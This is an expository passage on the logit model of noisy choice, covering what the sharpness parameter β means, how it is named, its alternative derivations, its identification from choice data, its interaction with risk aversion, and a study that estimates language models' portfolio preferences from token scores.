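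Standard welfare calculations treat the noise as taste. Woerman, for example, counts it as utility and converts the log-sum into money by dividing it by the marginal utility of income. If some of the noise is error, the calculation includes satisfaction that people never receive. Goeree and colleagues allow for both sources of noise. An estimate of β alone does not show how much people would gain from better information.

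### Randomness, loss and sensitivity as measures of difficulty

Researchers who want to know which choices people find hard may look at how random the choices are, how confident people feel, or how weakly choices respond to changes in the options. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these measures are not always reliable signs of how much people lose by choosing badly.

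Chambers and colleagues model a person who faces two options of unknown utility, receives imperfect information, and picks the option with the higher expected utility. The quality of this information affects three things: how random the person's choice is in each situation, how confident the person is that the chosen option is the better one, and the expected payoff. They prove that the ranking of two kinds of information on any two of these measures does not determine their ranking on the third.

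One example has four equally likely situations. In two of them, one option is worth 10 and the other 0, and in the other two, the values are 1 and 0. Two people, Ann and Ben, have different information.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the stakes are 10 | 49% and 50% | 48% and 48% |
| Correct when the stakes are 1 | 90% and 90% | 95% and 95% |
| Average confidence | about 0.70 | 0.715 |
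| Expected payoff | 2.925 | 2.875 |

Ben's choices are less random than Ann's in every situation, since a 52–48 split is further from even than 51–49 or 50–50. He is also more confident, which is justified because he picks the better option more often. But he earns less because he does slightly worse when the stakes are high, and neither randomness nor confidence reflects the size of the loss from a mistake.

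The logit model rules this out when only β changes. Chambers and colleagues show that, for a given choice problem, less noise always goes with less randomness, more confidence and a higher expected payoff. Raising β makes the correct choice more likely in every situation where the options differ, so it cannot trade accuracy at high stakes for accuracy at low stakes, as Ben's information does. Analysts still have to look at each situation separately, because if the car is better on half of all days and the train is better by the same amount on the other half, the pooled shares are 50–50 at every β.

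The agreement between randomness and expected loss also disappears when the choice problems differ, even at the same β. In the table of expected losses, a gap of 0.1 produces almost completely random choice and a loss of 0.048, while a gap of 1.28 produces far less randomness but a loss nearly six times as large. Using randomness to decide where people need help would therefore prioritize the choice with the smaller loss.

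Even within the logit model, sensitivity is a poor guide to sharpness. Chambers and colleagues measure sensitivity by how much the choice probability changes when one option's utility changes, which is the slope βP(1 − P). Raising β increases this slope directly, but it also moves P, the probability of choosing the better option, towards 1, which shrinks P(1 − P). If Δ is the utility difference between the options, raising β lowers the slope once βΔ tanh(βΔ/2) exceeds 1, at βΔ ≈ 1.54, when the better option has a probability of about 82 per cent.

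With a utility gap of 1, the slope of the choice curve is 0.197 at β = 1, rises to 0.224 at β = 1.54, and falls to 0.136 at β = 3. At this gap, a commuter with β = 3 responds less to a small fare cut than one with β = 1, although the first makes far fewer mistakes. Chambers and colleagues prove that no smooth, symmetric curve of this type, logistic or otherwise, becomes steeper at every gap as noise falls. For positive gaps, the probability can rise only from 0.5 to 1, so a curve that rises faster near zero has less left to rise further out.

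Another proposed measure is the compensation a person would require to switch to the other option. Measured in utility, the average compensation is exactly twice the expected gain over choosing at random, so it ranks information the same way the expected payoff does. This result assumes that people understand how good their information is. Researchers would also observe compensation in money, which tracks utility only approximately.

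### Names and conventions

The parameter β has many names. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, calls it the inverse temperature, and *Modeling flexible behavior in childhood to adulthood shows age-dependent learning mechanisms* calls it "value sensitivity". *EvoQRE* calls it the "rationality parameter", a name that presupposes that the noise is error.

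More seriously, the same symbol can stand for sharpness in one paper and noise in another. Game theorists usually follow Goeree and colleagues in using λ for sharpness. But *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), also about games, uses λ for noise, so choice becomes sharp as λ goes to 0. Chambers and colleagues also use λ for noise, as does *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), where the noise can change as a person deliberates.

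The parameter's name is no more reliable than its symbol as a guide to whether it multiplies or divides value. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, the temperature τ divides value, as the physical analogy suggests. In *A model-based analysis of impulsivity using a slot-machine gambling paradigm*, the "decision temperature" multiplies value, with an extra factor of 2. The table gives the conversions.

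| Symbol and name | Used by | β in the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| λ, precision | Goeree and colleagues | λ |
| λ, noise | *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* | 1/λ |
| μ, scale parameter | Bierlaire | μ |
| σ, scale parameter | Woerman | 1/σ |
| β, intensity of choice | Alorić and colleagues | β |
| τ, temperature | *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* | 1/τ |
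| β, decision temperature | *A model-based analysis of impulsivity using a slot-machine gambling paradigm* | 2β |
| k, inverse temperature | *Predicting continuous outcomes* | 3^k − 1 |

The meaning of θ also varies, since some authors use it for the noise, while *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* uses it to set the level of sharpness. In that paper, β on trial t is θ(t/10)^c, so θ is the sharpness on the tenth trial and c controls how sharpness changes with practice.

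Studies of language models involve two different temperatures. These models produce text one token, or word fragment, at a time, by scoring every possible token and drawing one at random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this is exactly a logit model, with the score as systematic utility and the temperature setting as the scale of the Gumbel noise. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, estimates how sharply a model's finished decisions, such as which insurance claim to pass on for review, follow expected utility, and calls this sharpness α. He varied the temperature setting of two language models on two tasks and found a clear effect on α in only two of the four combinations. The inverse of the temperature setting therefore can't replace an estimate of α.

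## Other explanations of noisy choice that give the same formula

Gumbel noise produces the logit formula, but so do other mechanisms. The formula also describes a person whose utilities contain no noise, but for whom choosing precisely takes effort or who prefers to vary their choices. A good fit to the formula therefore does not show that utilities contain Gumbel noise.

### Maximising expected utility plus entropy

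Suppose the commuter picks the three probabilities directly. Expected utility, Σ P_i V_i, is highest if they always drive. They will mix only if spreading the probabilities out has some value of its own. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ P_i ln P_i, which is 0 when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n options are equally likely. Let the commuter maximise

Σ P_i V_i − (1/β) Σ P_i ln P_i, subject to Σ P_i = 1.

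Lagrange's method deals with the constraint by subtracting κ(Σ P_i − 1), where κ is a number to be found. Setting the derivative with respect to P_i to zero gives

V_i − (1/β)(ln P_i + 1) − κ = 0, so P_i = exp(βV_i) · exp(−1 − βκ).

The last factor is the same for every option. Because the probabilities add up to 1, it must equal 1/Σ_j exp(βV_j), which gives the logit formula. The maximum is unique because entropy is strictly concave. Every option has positive probability because the rate at which entropy rises with an option's probability goes to infinity as that probability approaches zero.

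At β = 1, the commuter's alternatives compare as follows.

| Probabilities | Expected utility | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the car | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One third each | 1 | 1.099 | 2.099 |
| Logit formula | 1.575 | 0.832 | 2.408 |

The highest total, 2.408, is the log-sum. At the logit probabilities, moving a little probability from the bus to the car adds 2 units of expected utility and removes 2 units of entropy per unit of probability moved, so the commuter has no reason to move any.

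Physicists know this solution as the Boltzmann distribution. The probability that a system at temperature T is in state i, with energy E_i, is proportional to exp(−E_i/kT), where k is a constant. Writing V_i for −E_i and β for 1/kT gives the logit formula, which is why β is often called the inverse temperature. The distribution minimises free energy, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy, and reversing the sign gives the commuter's problem. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) builds a theory of bounded rationality on this parallel. The shared mathematics does not imply a shared mechanism, since a commuter's choice involves no exchange of energy like that between a molecule and its surroundings.

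### Effort and the wish to mix

The entropy term can be interpreted as effort. A sleepy commuter may walk to the car out of habit when they meant to take the train, and avoiding such slips takes concentration. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, model a person who must make an effort to carry out a choice reliably, and they subtract the disutility of that effort from the utility of the outcome. One form of this disutility, which they derive from axioms, yields the logit formula.

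If choosing completely at random takes no effort, the effort cost is (ln n − entropy)/β. For the commuter at β = 1, this cost is 0.266 and net utility is 1.309. The constant ln n doesn't affect the choice probabilities, but it changes the value of having more options. Adding an equally good second option to a single one leaves net utility unchanged, whereas it would add ln 2/β if the noise reflected taste. Mattsson and Weibull identify this adjustment for the number of options as a difference from the random utility approach.

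People may also randomize their choices on purpose. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, describe someone who is unsure of their tastes and guards against the worst case. This person imagines an opponent who adds a term ε_i to the utility of each option to make the choice turn out badly. Lower values of ε_i carry a larger penalty for the opponent, who therefore reserves them for the options the person picks most often. With the cost function that leads to the logit formula, the opponent sets ε_i = −(ln P_i)/β. At β = 1, this is 0.408 for the car, 1.408 for the train and 2.408 for the bus. Adding the systematic utilities gives 2.408 for all three, so the person has no reason to change the probabilities. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the same model can represent a wish to avoid regret about the options not taken.

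Entropy is one of many possible rewards for randomising. Fudenberg and colleagues study every model in which a person maximises expected utility minus Σ c(P_i), where c is a convex function. They show that, with rich enough data, the logit formula holds only if c is proportional to P ln P, apart from terms that never affect choice.

Their alternative c(P) = −ln P shows how much the shape of the cost function matters. Suppose one option has a utility of 1 and all its rivals have a utility of 0. Against one rival, the better option has a probability of 0.618, or odds of 1.62. Against ten rivals, its probability is 0.099, and its odds against each rival are only 1.10. The logit formula would keep those odds at 1.62 for any number of rivals. The entropy derivation thus replaces an assumption about the shape of the noise with an equally specific one about the shape of a cost.

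### Rational inattention

The argument for entropy is more substantial when the cost is that of acquiring information. In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, a person does not know what the options are worth but starts with beliefs about this, called a prior. Before choosing, they can investigate anything in as much detail as they like. Each unit of expected reduction in the entropy of their beliefs costs 1/β. Finding out which of two equally likely possibilities is true therefore costs (ln 2)/β, or about 0.693/β. In general, the cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the person would have to ask.

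The person then takes the option that looks best. It would be wasteful to pay for a distinction that makes no difference to the choice, so an optimal investigation ends in only one possible state of belief for each option. This lets Matějka and McKay rewrite the whole problem as a choice of probabilities, with the solution

P(i) = P⁰_i exp(βV_i) / Σ_j P⁰_j exp(βV_j).

Here V_i is the actual value of option i on this occasion. The weight P⁰_i is the probability of choosing option i, averaged over all the situations the person considers possible, and it reflects how attractive the option looks before the person learns anything. The log-odds between two options become βΔ + ln(P⁰_i/P⁰_j), so prior attractiveness adds a constant and β still multiplies the actual utility gap.

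When all the weights are equal, they cancel and leave the plain logit formula. Matějka and McKay prove that this happens when the options are interchangeable in the prior, meaning that swapping their names would not change the person's beliefs. The choice probabilities then don't depend on any other feature of the prior.

For an example where the two formulas differ, suppose a commuter knows that the train is worth 0.5. A new bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, and the commuter believes it is fast with probability q. Let β = 2. The bus's weight p must equal its average choice probability, and solving that condition gives

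p = (q(1 + e) − 1)/(e − 1),

where e ≈ 2.718. If the expression is negative, p is 0, and if it exceeds 1, p is 1.

| Prior probability that the bus is fast | Takes the bus if it is fast | Takes the bus if it is slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 84% |

The plain formula uses only the actual payoffs, so it gives 73 and 27 per cent in every row. It matches the model at q = 0.5, where the bus and the train look equally good in advance. A commuter with q = 0.3 usually misses out on a fast bus because a thorough check isn't worth the effort, and one with q = 0.25 doesn't check at all. An analyst who fitted the plain formula to the commuter with q = 0.3 would conclude that this person dislikes buses by about 1.3 units of utility, when they are only pessimistic about this particular bus.

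Matějka and McKay show that multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by that constant. If the payoffs double, the commuter with q = 0.25 starts to investigate, and takes the bus 61 per cent of the time when it is fast and 3 per cent of the time when it is slow.

The model can also produce behaviour that no random utility model allows. If the original commuter with q = 0.25 is given a third option, worth 3 if the bus is slow and −3 if it is fast, a mistake about the bus matters so much that the commuter checks carefully, and takes the bus 99.9 per cent of the time when it is fast. Adding an option has raised the bus's probability from zero. This can't happen in a random utility model, where the bus is chosen only if it has a higher utility than every other option, and a new option just adds one more to that comparison.

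### What would change the sharpness

The drift diffusion model, which Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) describe in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, leads to the same formula by modelling how a decision develops over time. A person choosing between two options receives a noisy signal at every instant and keeps a running total. The total drifts towards the better option at a rate of αΔ, where α measures the clarity of the signals, plus normal noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time. The person chooses one option if the total reaches b first and the other if it reaches −b first.

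If the steps are small, the person chooses the better option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2αbΔ)). This is the two-option logit formula with β = 2αb, even though the noise is normal. Doubling the threshold b doubles the sharpness, but it also makes the average decision take about twice as long when the options are far apart and about four times as long when they are nearly equal.

The same estimate of β can therefore mean quite different things.

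| Source of the noise | What 1/β measures | What would raise β |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in taste between people | Spread of tastes that the analyst does not observe | A more uniform population, or better data on each person |
| Effort of avoiding slips | Cost of careful execution | A choice that is easier to carry out |
| Wish to mix | Strength of people's doubts about their own utility | Firmer knowledge of their own tastes |
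| Cost of information | Cost of each unit of information | Information that is easier to get or absorb |
| Accumulation of evidence | 1/(2αb) | More time to decide, or clearer signals |

Higher stakes widen the utility gaps but do not change β, as long as the noise or information cost stays the same. This does not hold in some models of inattention, where people have a fixed capacity for information instead of a cost per unit. Doubling the payoffs then doubles the value of that capacity, but people cannot tell the options apart any better, so their choices do not change. In the plain formula, β would appear to halve.

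Bouchaud (2013), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, adds that there is no reason to expect everyone to have the same β. An estimate of β for a whole population may reflect a mix of careful and careless people, as well as any differences in taste.

### Experiments on the source of the noise

Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether people vary their choices on purpose. They asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between two lotteries at a time. Each lottery paid one of four amounts with equal probability. In the first part, ten pairs each came up three times, with other questions in between. In a later part, seven of the pairs came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. Only one randomly selected round from the two parts counted for payment, so the students could not build a portfolio from their answers.

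When the repetitions were far apart, 90 per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. When the repetitions were in a row, 71 per cent did. Almost all the switching involved four pairs in which neither lottery was clearly better. In the first part, each pair also appeared once with the option of paying 5 cents to settle the choice by a simulated coin flip, and 29 per cent of the students paid at least once. In a questionnaire at the end, most of those who had switched in a row said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify.

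If tastes drift slowly, or if people study a question once and then stick to their answer, they should answer the same way three times in a row. About 23 per cent of the students fitted this pattern, switching only when the repetitions were far apart. Another 61 per cent switched both when the repetitions were far apart and when they came in a row, in a way that fits deliberate mixing. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that such mixing was the main source of the variation. They acknowledge that this conclusion assumes the noise does not change between repetitions seconds apart. If the noise takes a new value at every question, an ordinary random utility model predicts the same switching.

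The fact that some students paid for the coin is stronger evidence of deliberate mixing. Someone who maximises expected utility at the moment of choice would never pay for it, because a mixture of two lotteries cannot be worth more than the better one. But most students never paid, so this evidence applies only to a minority.

Agranov and Ortoleva also cite evidence from outside the laboratory, from work by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker on applicants to German universities. These applicants submit several rankings of universities at the same time, although only one will count. A significant fraction submitted rankings that contradicted each other without any strategic reason, which a change of taste over time cannot explain.

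In another short experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked one of the difficult questions three times in a row for ten times the money. Half the participants switched, about the same share as before. If the noise came from a fixed cost of effort or information, raising the stakes this much should have reduced switching considerably, unless most participants were almost exactly indifferent.

The findings are also hard to reconcile with the logit formula itself. In one pair, students chose between 17 tokens for certain and an even chance of 17 or 18. The expected values differed by half a token, yet only 6 per cent of the students switched when the repetitions were far apart. In another pair the difference was 7.25 tokens, and 39 per cent switched. If all the students valued lotteries at their expected payoff and shared one β, β would have to be about 7.7 per token to produce the first switching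 rate and about 0.24 to produce the second.

Risk aversion could make the second gap smaller than it looks. But Agranov and Ortoleva also estimated expected utilities from each student's decisions in an investment task, and these could not explain the extra switching on difficult pairs either. The experiment supports the idea that people want to mix, but not the entropy version of it, in which randomness depends only on the utility gap and β. People seem to respond to how hard two options are to compare as well as to how much better one is.

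In tasks where people learn from experience, the noise may enter before the choice. Suppose someone updates their estimate of a slot machine's value after each payout by moving it 30 per cent of the way towards the latest result, but makes a small random error in the calculation. After the next update, 70 per cent of that error remains, and after the one following, 49 per cent. An error in choosing does not carry over into later estimates in this way. An analyst who assumes perfect updating will attribute both kinds of error to the choice and underestimate β. The two are distinguishable in principle, because learning errors make a person favour the same wrong option for several trials.

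### Mathematical convenience

Bouchaud, a physicist who uses the logit formula in his own models, thinks the arguments for it are rather weak. He thinks people use it mainly because it is "mathematically very convenient". The formula lets them borrow ready-made results from statistical physics. He finds no deep reason for Gumbel noise, and Matějka and McKay agree that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological justification for it.

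Rational inattention partly answers him, because counting yes-or-no questions gives a reason for using entropy other than convenience. But Matějka and McKay say that their results depend crucially on this cost function, and it is a strong assumption. It implies that equally informative questions are equally hard to answer, whereas a commuter can read a fare off a sign much more easily than find out how often the bus is late.

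Bouchaud mentions another argument. Suppose someone makes two unrelated decisions, such as how to travel and what to eat. The utilities of the two decisions add, and their probabilities multiply. If each option's probability is proportional to some function f of its utility, then f(V₁ + V₂) must be proportional to f(V₁)f(V₂), and only an exponential function has this property. Bouchaud considers such arguments somewhat ad hoc. This one also assumes that probabilities are proportional to a value for each option, which is already Luce's model.

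The logit formula is approximately right for many other choice rules when utility gaps are small. Suppose a smooth rule for two options chooses the better one with probability 1/2 + R(Δ), where Δ is the utility gap and R(−Δ) = −R(Δ). Bouchaud shows that the log-odds are then 4R′(0)Δ plus terms in Δ³ and higher powers, so for small Δ every such rule is approximately a logit model with β = 4R′(0).

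When one option is much better than the other, the logit formula predicts far more mistakes than normal noise does, as the comparison with probit showed. Convenience is therefore a reasonable defence of the formula when the options are close in value, but not when a conclusion depends on how often people make rare mistakes.

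## What choice data can and cannot reveal about sharpness

Because β only multiplies utility, doubling a commuter's sharpness and halving every systematic utility leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Even an unlimited number of observed choices would therefore reveal only the product βΔ, not the sharpness β or the utility gap Δ separately.

*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice again repeat their answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. If someone picks the better option with probability P and the noise takes a new value each time, the chance of a repeat is P² + (1 − P)². Setting this to 0.8 gives P = 0.887 and βΔ ≈ 2.1. Many combinations of sharpness β and utility difference Δ give that same product, so the repeat rate alone cannot show how sharp the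 person is.

For a journey, McFadden's weighted sum might be V = −a × minutes − c × cost, where a and c are the weights on time and money. Fitting the model gives two coefficients, the products βa and βc. Analysts often say they have set β to 1, but Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that this is another way of saying that the data identify only these products.

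### Ratios and relative sharpness

Dividing one coefficient by the other cancels β. Hess and Rose fitted the plain logit model to Danish survey data in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes with different travel times and costs. Without their minus signs, the coefficients were 0.0365 per minute and 0.0578 per krone. Their ratio is 0.63 kroner per minute, so people would pay about 38 kroner to save an hour, whatever β is. Predicting shares doesn't require a separate value of β either, as long as the people and choices are similar to those in the data.

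Choice data can also reveal one group's sharpness relative to another's, if both groups have the same weights. The table shows three invented groups of commuters who can pay extra for a faster train.

| Group | Time coefficient, per minute | Cost coefficient, per pound | Value of an hour | Pay £2 to save 20 minutes | Pay £1 to save 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.20 | £12 | 60% | 73% |
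| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | £12 | 55% | 62% |
| C | 0.04 | 0.10 | £24 | 65% | 75% |

Groups A and B have the same tastes, with a = 0.04 and c = 0.20, but β is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The log-odds of paying are therefore twice as large in group A (0.4 and 1.0) as in group B (0.2 and 0.5). An analyst who compared the coefficients directly might mistakenly conclude that people in group B care less about both time and money.

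In group C the log-odds are 0.6 and 1.1. Multiplying both of group A's figures by the same number can't produce these, so the two groups' tastes must differ, and the data then can't determine their relative sharpness. People in group C could have the same β as group A and care half as much about money, or they could have half the β, care equally about money and care twice as much about time.

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere turned this reasoning into a test. The analyst fits the model to each data set separately and then to both together, with one set of weights and a free factor for the relative sharpness of the second. If the joint model fits significantly worse, the analyst concludes that the weights differ and stops. Otherwise, the analyst checks whether fixing the factor at 1 worsens the fit, which would be evidence that sharpness differs. The method lets researchers combine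 survey answers with real purchases even if one source is noisier than the other. It needs at least two attributes, because with only one, each data set has a single coefficient and the two are always proportional. In small samples, the test can easily miss a real difference in tastes.

### Differences in sharpness between people

Tastes vary within groups too. Analysts usually allow for this with the mixed logit model, in which each person has their own coefficients and chooses by the logit formula. They estimate how the coefficients are distributed across people, typically assuming a normal distribution. In the 2000s Louviere and others argued that much of this apparent variation in taste was variation in sharpness. If so, a person's coefficients should all be large or all be small.

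Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model in which each person's coefficients are the product of a personal sharpness β and personal weights. They fitted it to ten sets of survey choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, food delivery, holidays and charge cards. On two criteria that penalise extra parameters, models with varying sharpness scored better than the mixed logit on all ten sets. In three of them, the best model let only sharpness vary between people.

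Letting sharpness alone vary accounted for a larger share of the improvement in fit for the medical and phone choices than for the others. This is consistent with the hypothesis that sharpness varies more when the options are complicated, which Fiebig and colleagues call preliminary. Their model also better described people who decided almost entirely on one attribute and people whose choices looked nearly random.

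Hess and Rose accept that people may well differ in sharpness (β), but say that models in which both β and the weights vary between people cannot measure those differences. The data reveal only the coefficients, which are the products of each person's β and weights. To separate the two, the usual version of the model assumes that the weights are uncorrelated across people, so it attributes any correlation between the coefficients to differences in sharpness.

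Tastes can be correlated for many other reasons. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, give the example of anglers who care most about the fish stock and also tend to care most about the beauty of the site. Buyers of efficient appliances who respond to rebates tend to respond to cheap loans too, although people who hate borrowing would reduce that correlation. If the correlation between two coefficients is 0.3, the data don't show how much of it comes from sharpness or from each of these other sources. With ten attributes there are 45 such correlations, and the usual version of the model represents them all with one parameter.

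Hess and Rose demonstrated the problem on the Danish data. In the next table, a log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| What varies between people | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −11,378.7 |
| Sharpness only | 3 | −10,257.3 |
| Weights, independently | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| Weights, independently, and sharpness | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Coefficients, with any correlation | 5 | −9,326.7 |

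Letting only sharpness vary adds one parameter and greatly improves the fit. But it also cuts the estimated value of an hour from 38 kroner to 9, which suggests that the sharpness parameter is capturing differences in taste.

The last two models are the same model written in two ways, so they fit equally well apart from simulation error. (The coefficients are lognormal in both, and the product of two lognormal variables is lognormal.) Both imply a correlation of about 0.75 between the logarithms of the time and cost coefficients. In one model this correlation comes from differences in sharpness, while the other doesn't specify a source. We can't tell from the data whether sharpness is the source, because the data would look the same if people who care more about cost also happened to care more about time. Sharpness may still seem a plausible explanation, since one might expect people who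 mind about cost to put up with longer journeys.

Fiebig and colleagues concede that choice data can't distinguish differences in sharpness between people from differences that scale all of a person's weights by the same factor, and that their model can be read as a more flexible distribution of tastes. Its better fit is still useful for prediction, but it doesn't measure how random different people are. Hess and Train describe a later comparison by Keane and Wasi, also on ten data sets, in which the form of correlation that fitted best changed from one data set to the next.

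Measuring sharpness itself requires information from outside the choices. Hess and Rose suggest relating it to recorded features of the person or the task, or using a separate measure such as how engaged people were with the survey. Measures of engagement can still mislead if engaged people also have different tastes.

### Sharpness in units of money

Analysts can fix the scale by measuring utility in money. Hess and Train do this by dividing utility by the price coefficient, so the scale of the noise becomes one over that coefficient. The price coefficient is then β, in units of one over money. In the plain Danish model, β is 0.0578 per krone, so the noise has a scale of 17 kroner and a standard deviation of about 22 kroner.

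This makes β easier to interpret, but we still cannot carry its value over to choices with different stakes. Suppose that people in an experiment choose the better of two options 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 50 pence more, so that β is 2 per pound. If β stays the same for two mortgages that differ in value by £500, βΔ is 1,000 and virtually nobody chooses the worse one. If the noise instead grows in proportion to the stakes, β falls to 0.002 per pound and 27 per cent of people choose the worse mortgage.

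The experiment used only one size of gap, so its data cannot distinguish between these predictions. Theory does not settle the matter either, because models of inattention differ on whether β falls as payoffs rise. Researchers must either assume an answer or vary the stakes, as some have done in games. Even with equal stakes, the noise in mortgage choices may come partly from sources absent from the laboratory, such as distrust of a particular bank.

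For choices between lotteries, Chen and Liu instead set utility to 0 at the lowest payoff and 1 at the highest, which lets them estimate the shape of the utility curve and the scale of the noise together. The value of β then depends on the range of payoffs. If the analyst extends the range from £0–£10 to £0–£100, β becomes ten times as large for someone whose utility is proportional to money, even though their behaviour has not changed. If their utility is the square root of money, β becomes only about 3.2 times as large. Converting β from one range to the other therefore requires knowing the utility curve above £10.

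### Risk aversion and the size of utility gaps

The scale of utility causes a less obvious problem when analysts estimate risk aversion. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A common formula gives an amount m the utility m^(1−r)/(1 − r), where r measures risk aversion, and uses ln m when r = 1. The standard random utility model uses each option's expected utility as its systematic utility and adds independent noise.

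A person with r ≈ 0.19 is indifferent between the gamble and the $5, and a person with any higher r prefers the $5. The next table shows the choice at increasing values of r. Its second column gives the certain amount that the person values as much as the gamble.

| Risk aversion r | Certain amount as good as the gamble | Expected utility of the gamble minus that of $5 | Takes the gamble: noise on expected utility, β = 1 | Takes the gamble: noise on r, β = 2.5 |
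|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 1.90 | 87% | 62% |
| 0.19 | about $5 | about 0 | about 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | −1.27 | 22% | 20% |
| 2 | $1.11 | −0.70 | 33% | 1% |
| 5 | $1.03 | −0.22 | 44% | under 0.01% |

The person with r = 5 values the gamble at only $1.03, but with noise on expected utility, they take it twice as often as the person with r = 0.75. This happens because the utility formula compresses the scale as r increases. At r = 5, every payoff of a dollar or more has a utility between −0.25 and 0, so two options can differ by at most 0.25. With β = 1, the worse option in a pair then has a probability of at least 44 per cent of being chosen.

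Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the same thing happens with any two gambles where people with low risk aversion prefer one and people with high risk aversion prefer the other. Beyond some level of r, the probability of choosing the riskier gamble starts to rise. The result holds for this utility formula and for the other common one, constant absolute risk aversion, and for any independent and identically distributed noise, Gumbel or not.

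An analyst who observes a probability of 33 per cent in the example therefore can't tell whether r is 2 or about 0.32. At β = 1, no value of r gives a probability below about 22 per cent. Larger payoffs worsen the problem by moving the turning point from 0.75 down towards 0.19, the value of r at which people are indifferent.

As a remedy, Apesteguia and Ballester add the noise to risk aversion itself. On each occasion the person's risk aversion is r plus a random term, and they take the gamble if the total is below 0.19. With logistic noise, this happens with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(0.19 − r))), which always falls as r rises. Here β is in units of one over risk aversion, so the 2.5 in the table is not comparable with the 1. Nobody in this model ever picks an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, but real people sometimes do, so Apesteguia and Ballester also add a small probability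 of a slip.

They compared the two models on 7,928 choices between lotteries by 253 Danish adults. The estimate of r was 0.66 with noise on expected utility and 0.75 with noise on r. For the most risk-averse fifth of the sample, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87. With noise on expected utility, the estimate of β was 0.28 for the whole sample and 129 for the most risk-averse fifth, though the second figure is very imprecise. With noise on r, it stayed between 2.5 and 2.9. In the first model, β more likely rose to offset the shrinking utility gaps than because the most risk-averse people are several hundred times as sharp as the sample as a whole.

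Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, call the criticism "extremely valid" but think it may go too far. Suppose two gambles have the same worst outcome, and one adds a little risk to the best outcomes. An extremely risk-averse person, who looks almost only at the worst outcome, will be close to indifferent between them, so a probability that drifts back towards 50 per cent is a sensible prediction. This defence does not apply to the $5 example, where the certain payment is much better than the gamble's worst outcome and the preference for it, measured in money, keeps growing with r.

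Keffert and Schweizer prefer to add the noise to amounts of money, which in the example means comparing $5 with the certain amount in the second column of the table. With β = 1 per dollar, the probability of taking the gamble falls from 87 per cent at r = 0 to 4 per cent at r = 0.75 and 2 per cent at r = 5. This simple version works whenever one option is certain. When both options are risky, it works with constant absolute risk aversion but not with the formula above. For that formula, they construct a more general measure of how much money would make the options equally good.

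They also re-estimated risk aversion for individuals in the same Danish data. When the standard model used one β for everyone, its estimates of r were "squashed together on a narrow range". Giving each person a separate β brought most of these estimates close to those of the other models. Each person's β then partly corrects for the size of their utility gaps, so it is a poor measure of how consistently they choose.

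### A case in which the scores are visible

Language models avoid one of these difficulties. They pick tokens by a logit rule in which the user sets the temperature, and the scores are sometimes visible. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses this to study how twelve models choose between investment portfolios. Each prompt described two portfolios, with expected returns of 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations of 10 to 55 per cent, and the model had to answer A or B. For seven models with public weights, the researchers read the scores of the two letters directly. For the other five, which were commercial, they mostly asked each question many times and estimated a logit model from the answers.

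The study assumes that a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s has utility m − r(m² + s²), where r is still risk aversion but on a different scale from before. The gap between the two scores is then κ times the utility gap, and the sharpness β is κ divided by the temperature. The researchers set the temperature to 1, so they can recover κ from answers alone. If they did not know the temperature, they could estimate only β. Reading the scores removes sampling error, but utility still needs a unit, which here is one percentage point of expected return.

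All twelve models were risk averse, with r between 0.003 and 0.011. The values of κ ranged much more widely, from 0.039 to 1.48. The next table applies the estimates for three models to a choice between a risky portfolio (return 12 per cent, standard deviation 40) and a safe one (return 6 per cent, standard deviation 10).

| Model | κ | r | Utility of risky minus safe | Chooses risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
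| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 1.1 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.0091 | −8.7 | 42% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.0045 | −1.2 | 15% |

Llama is twice as risk averse as Gemma but chooses the risky portfolio nearly three times as often, because its κ is 38 times smaller. Ranking the two models' risk aversion by their choice shares alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

The researchers also ran a test with known parameter values. They trained the Llama model to have κ = 1 and r = 0.0001, then estimated both from portfolio choices that it had not seen in training. The estimates were 1.001 and 0.00009.

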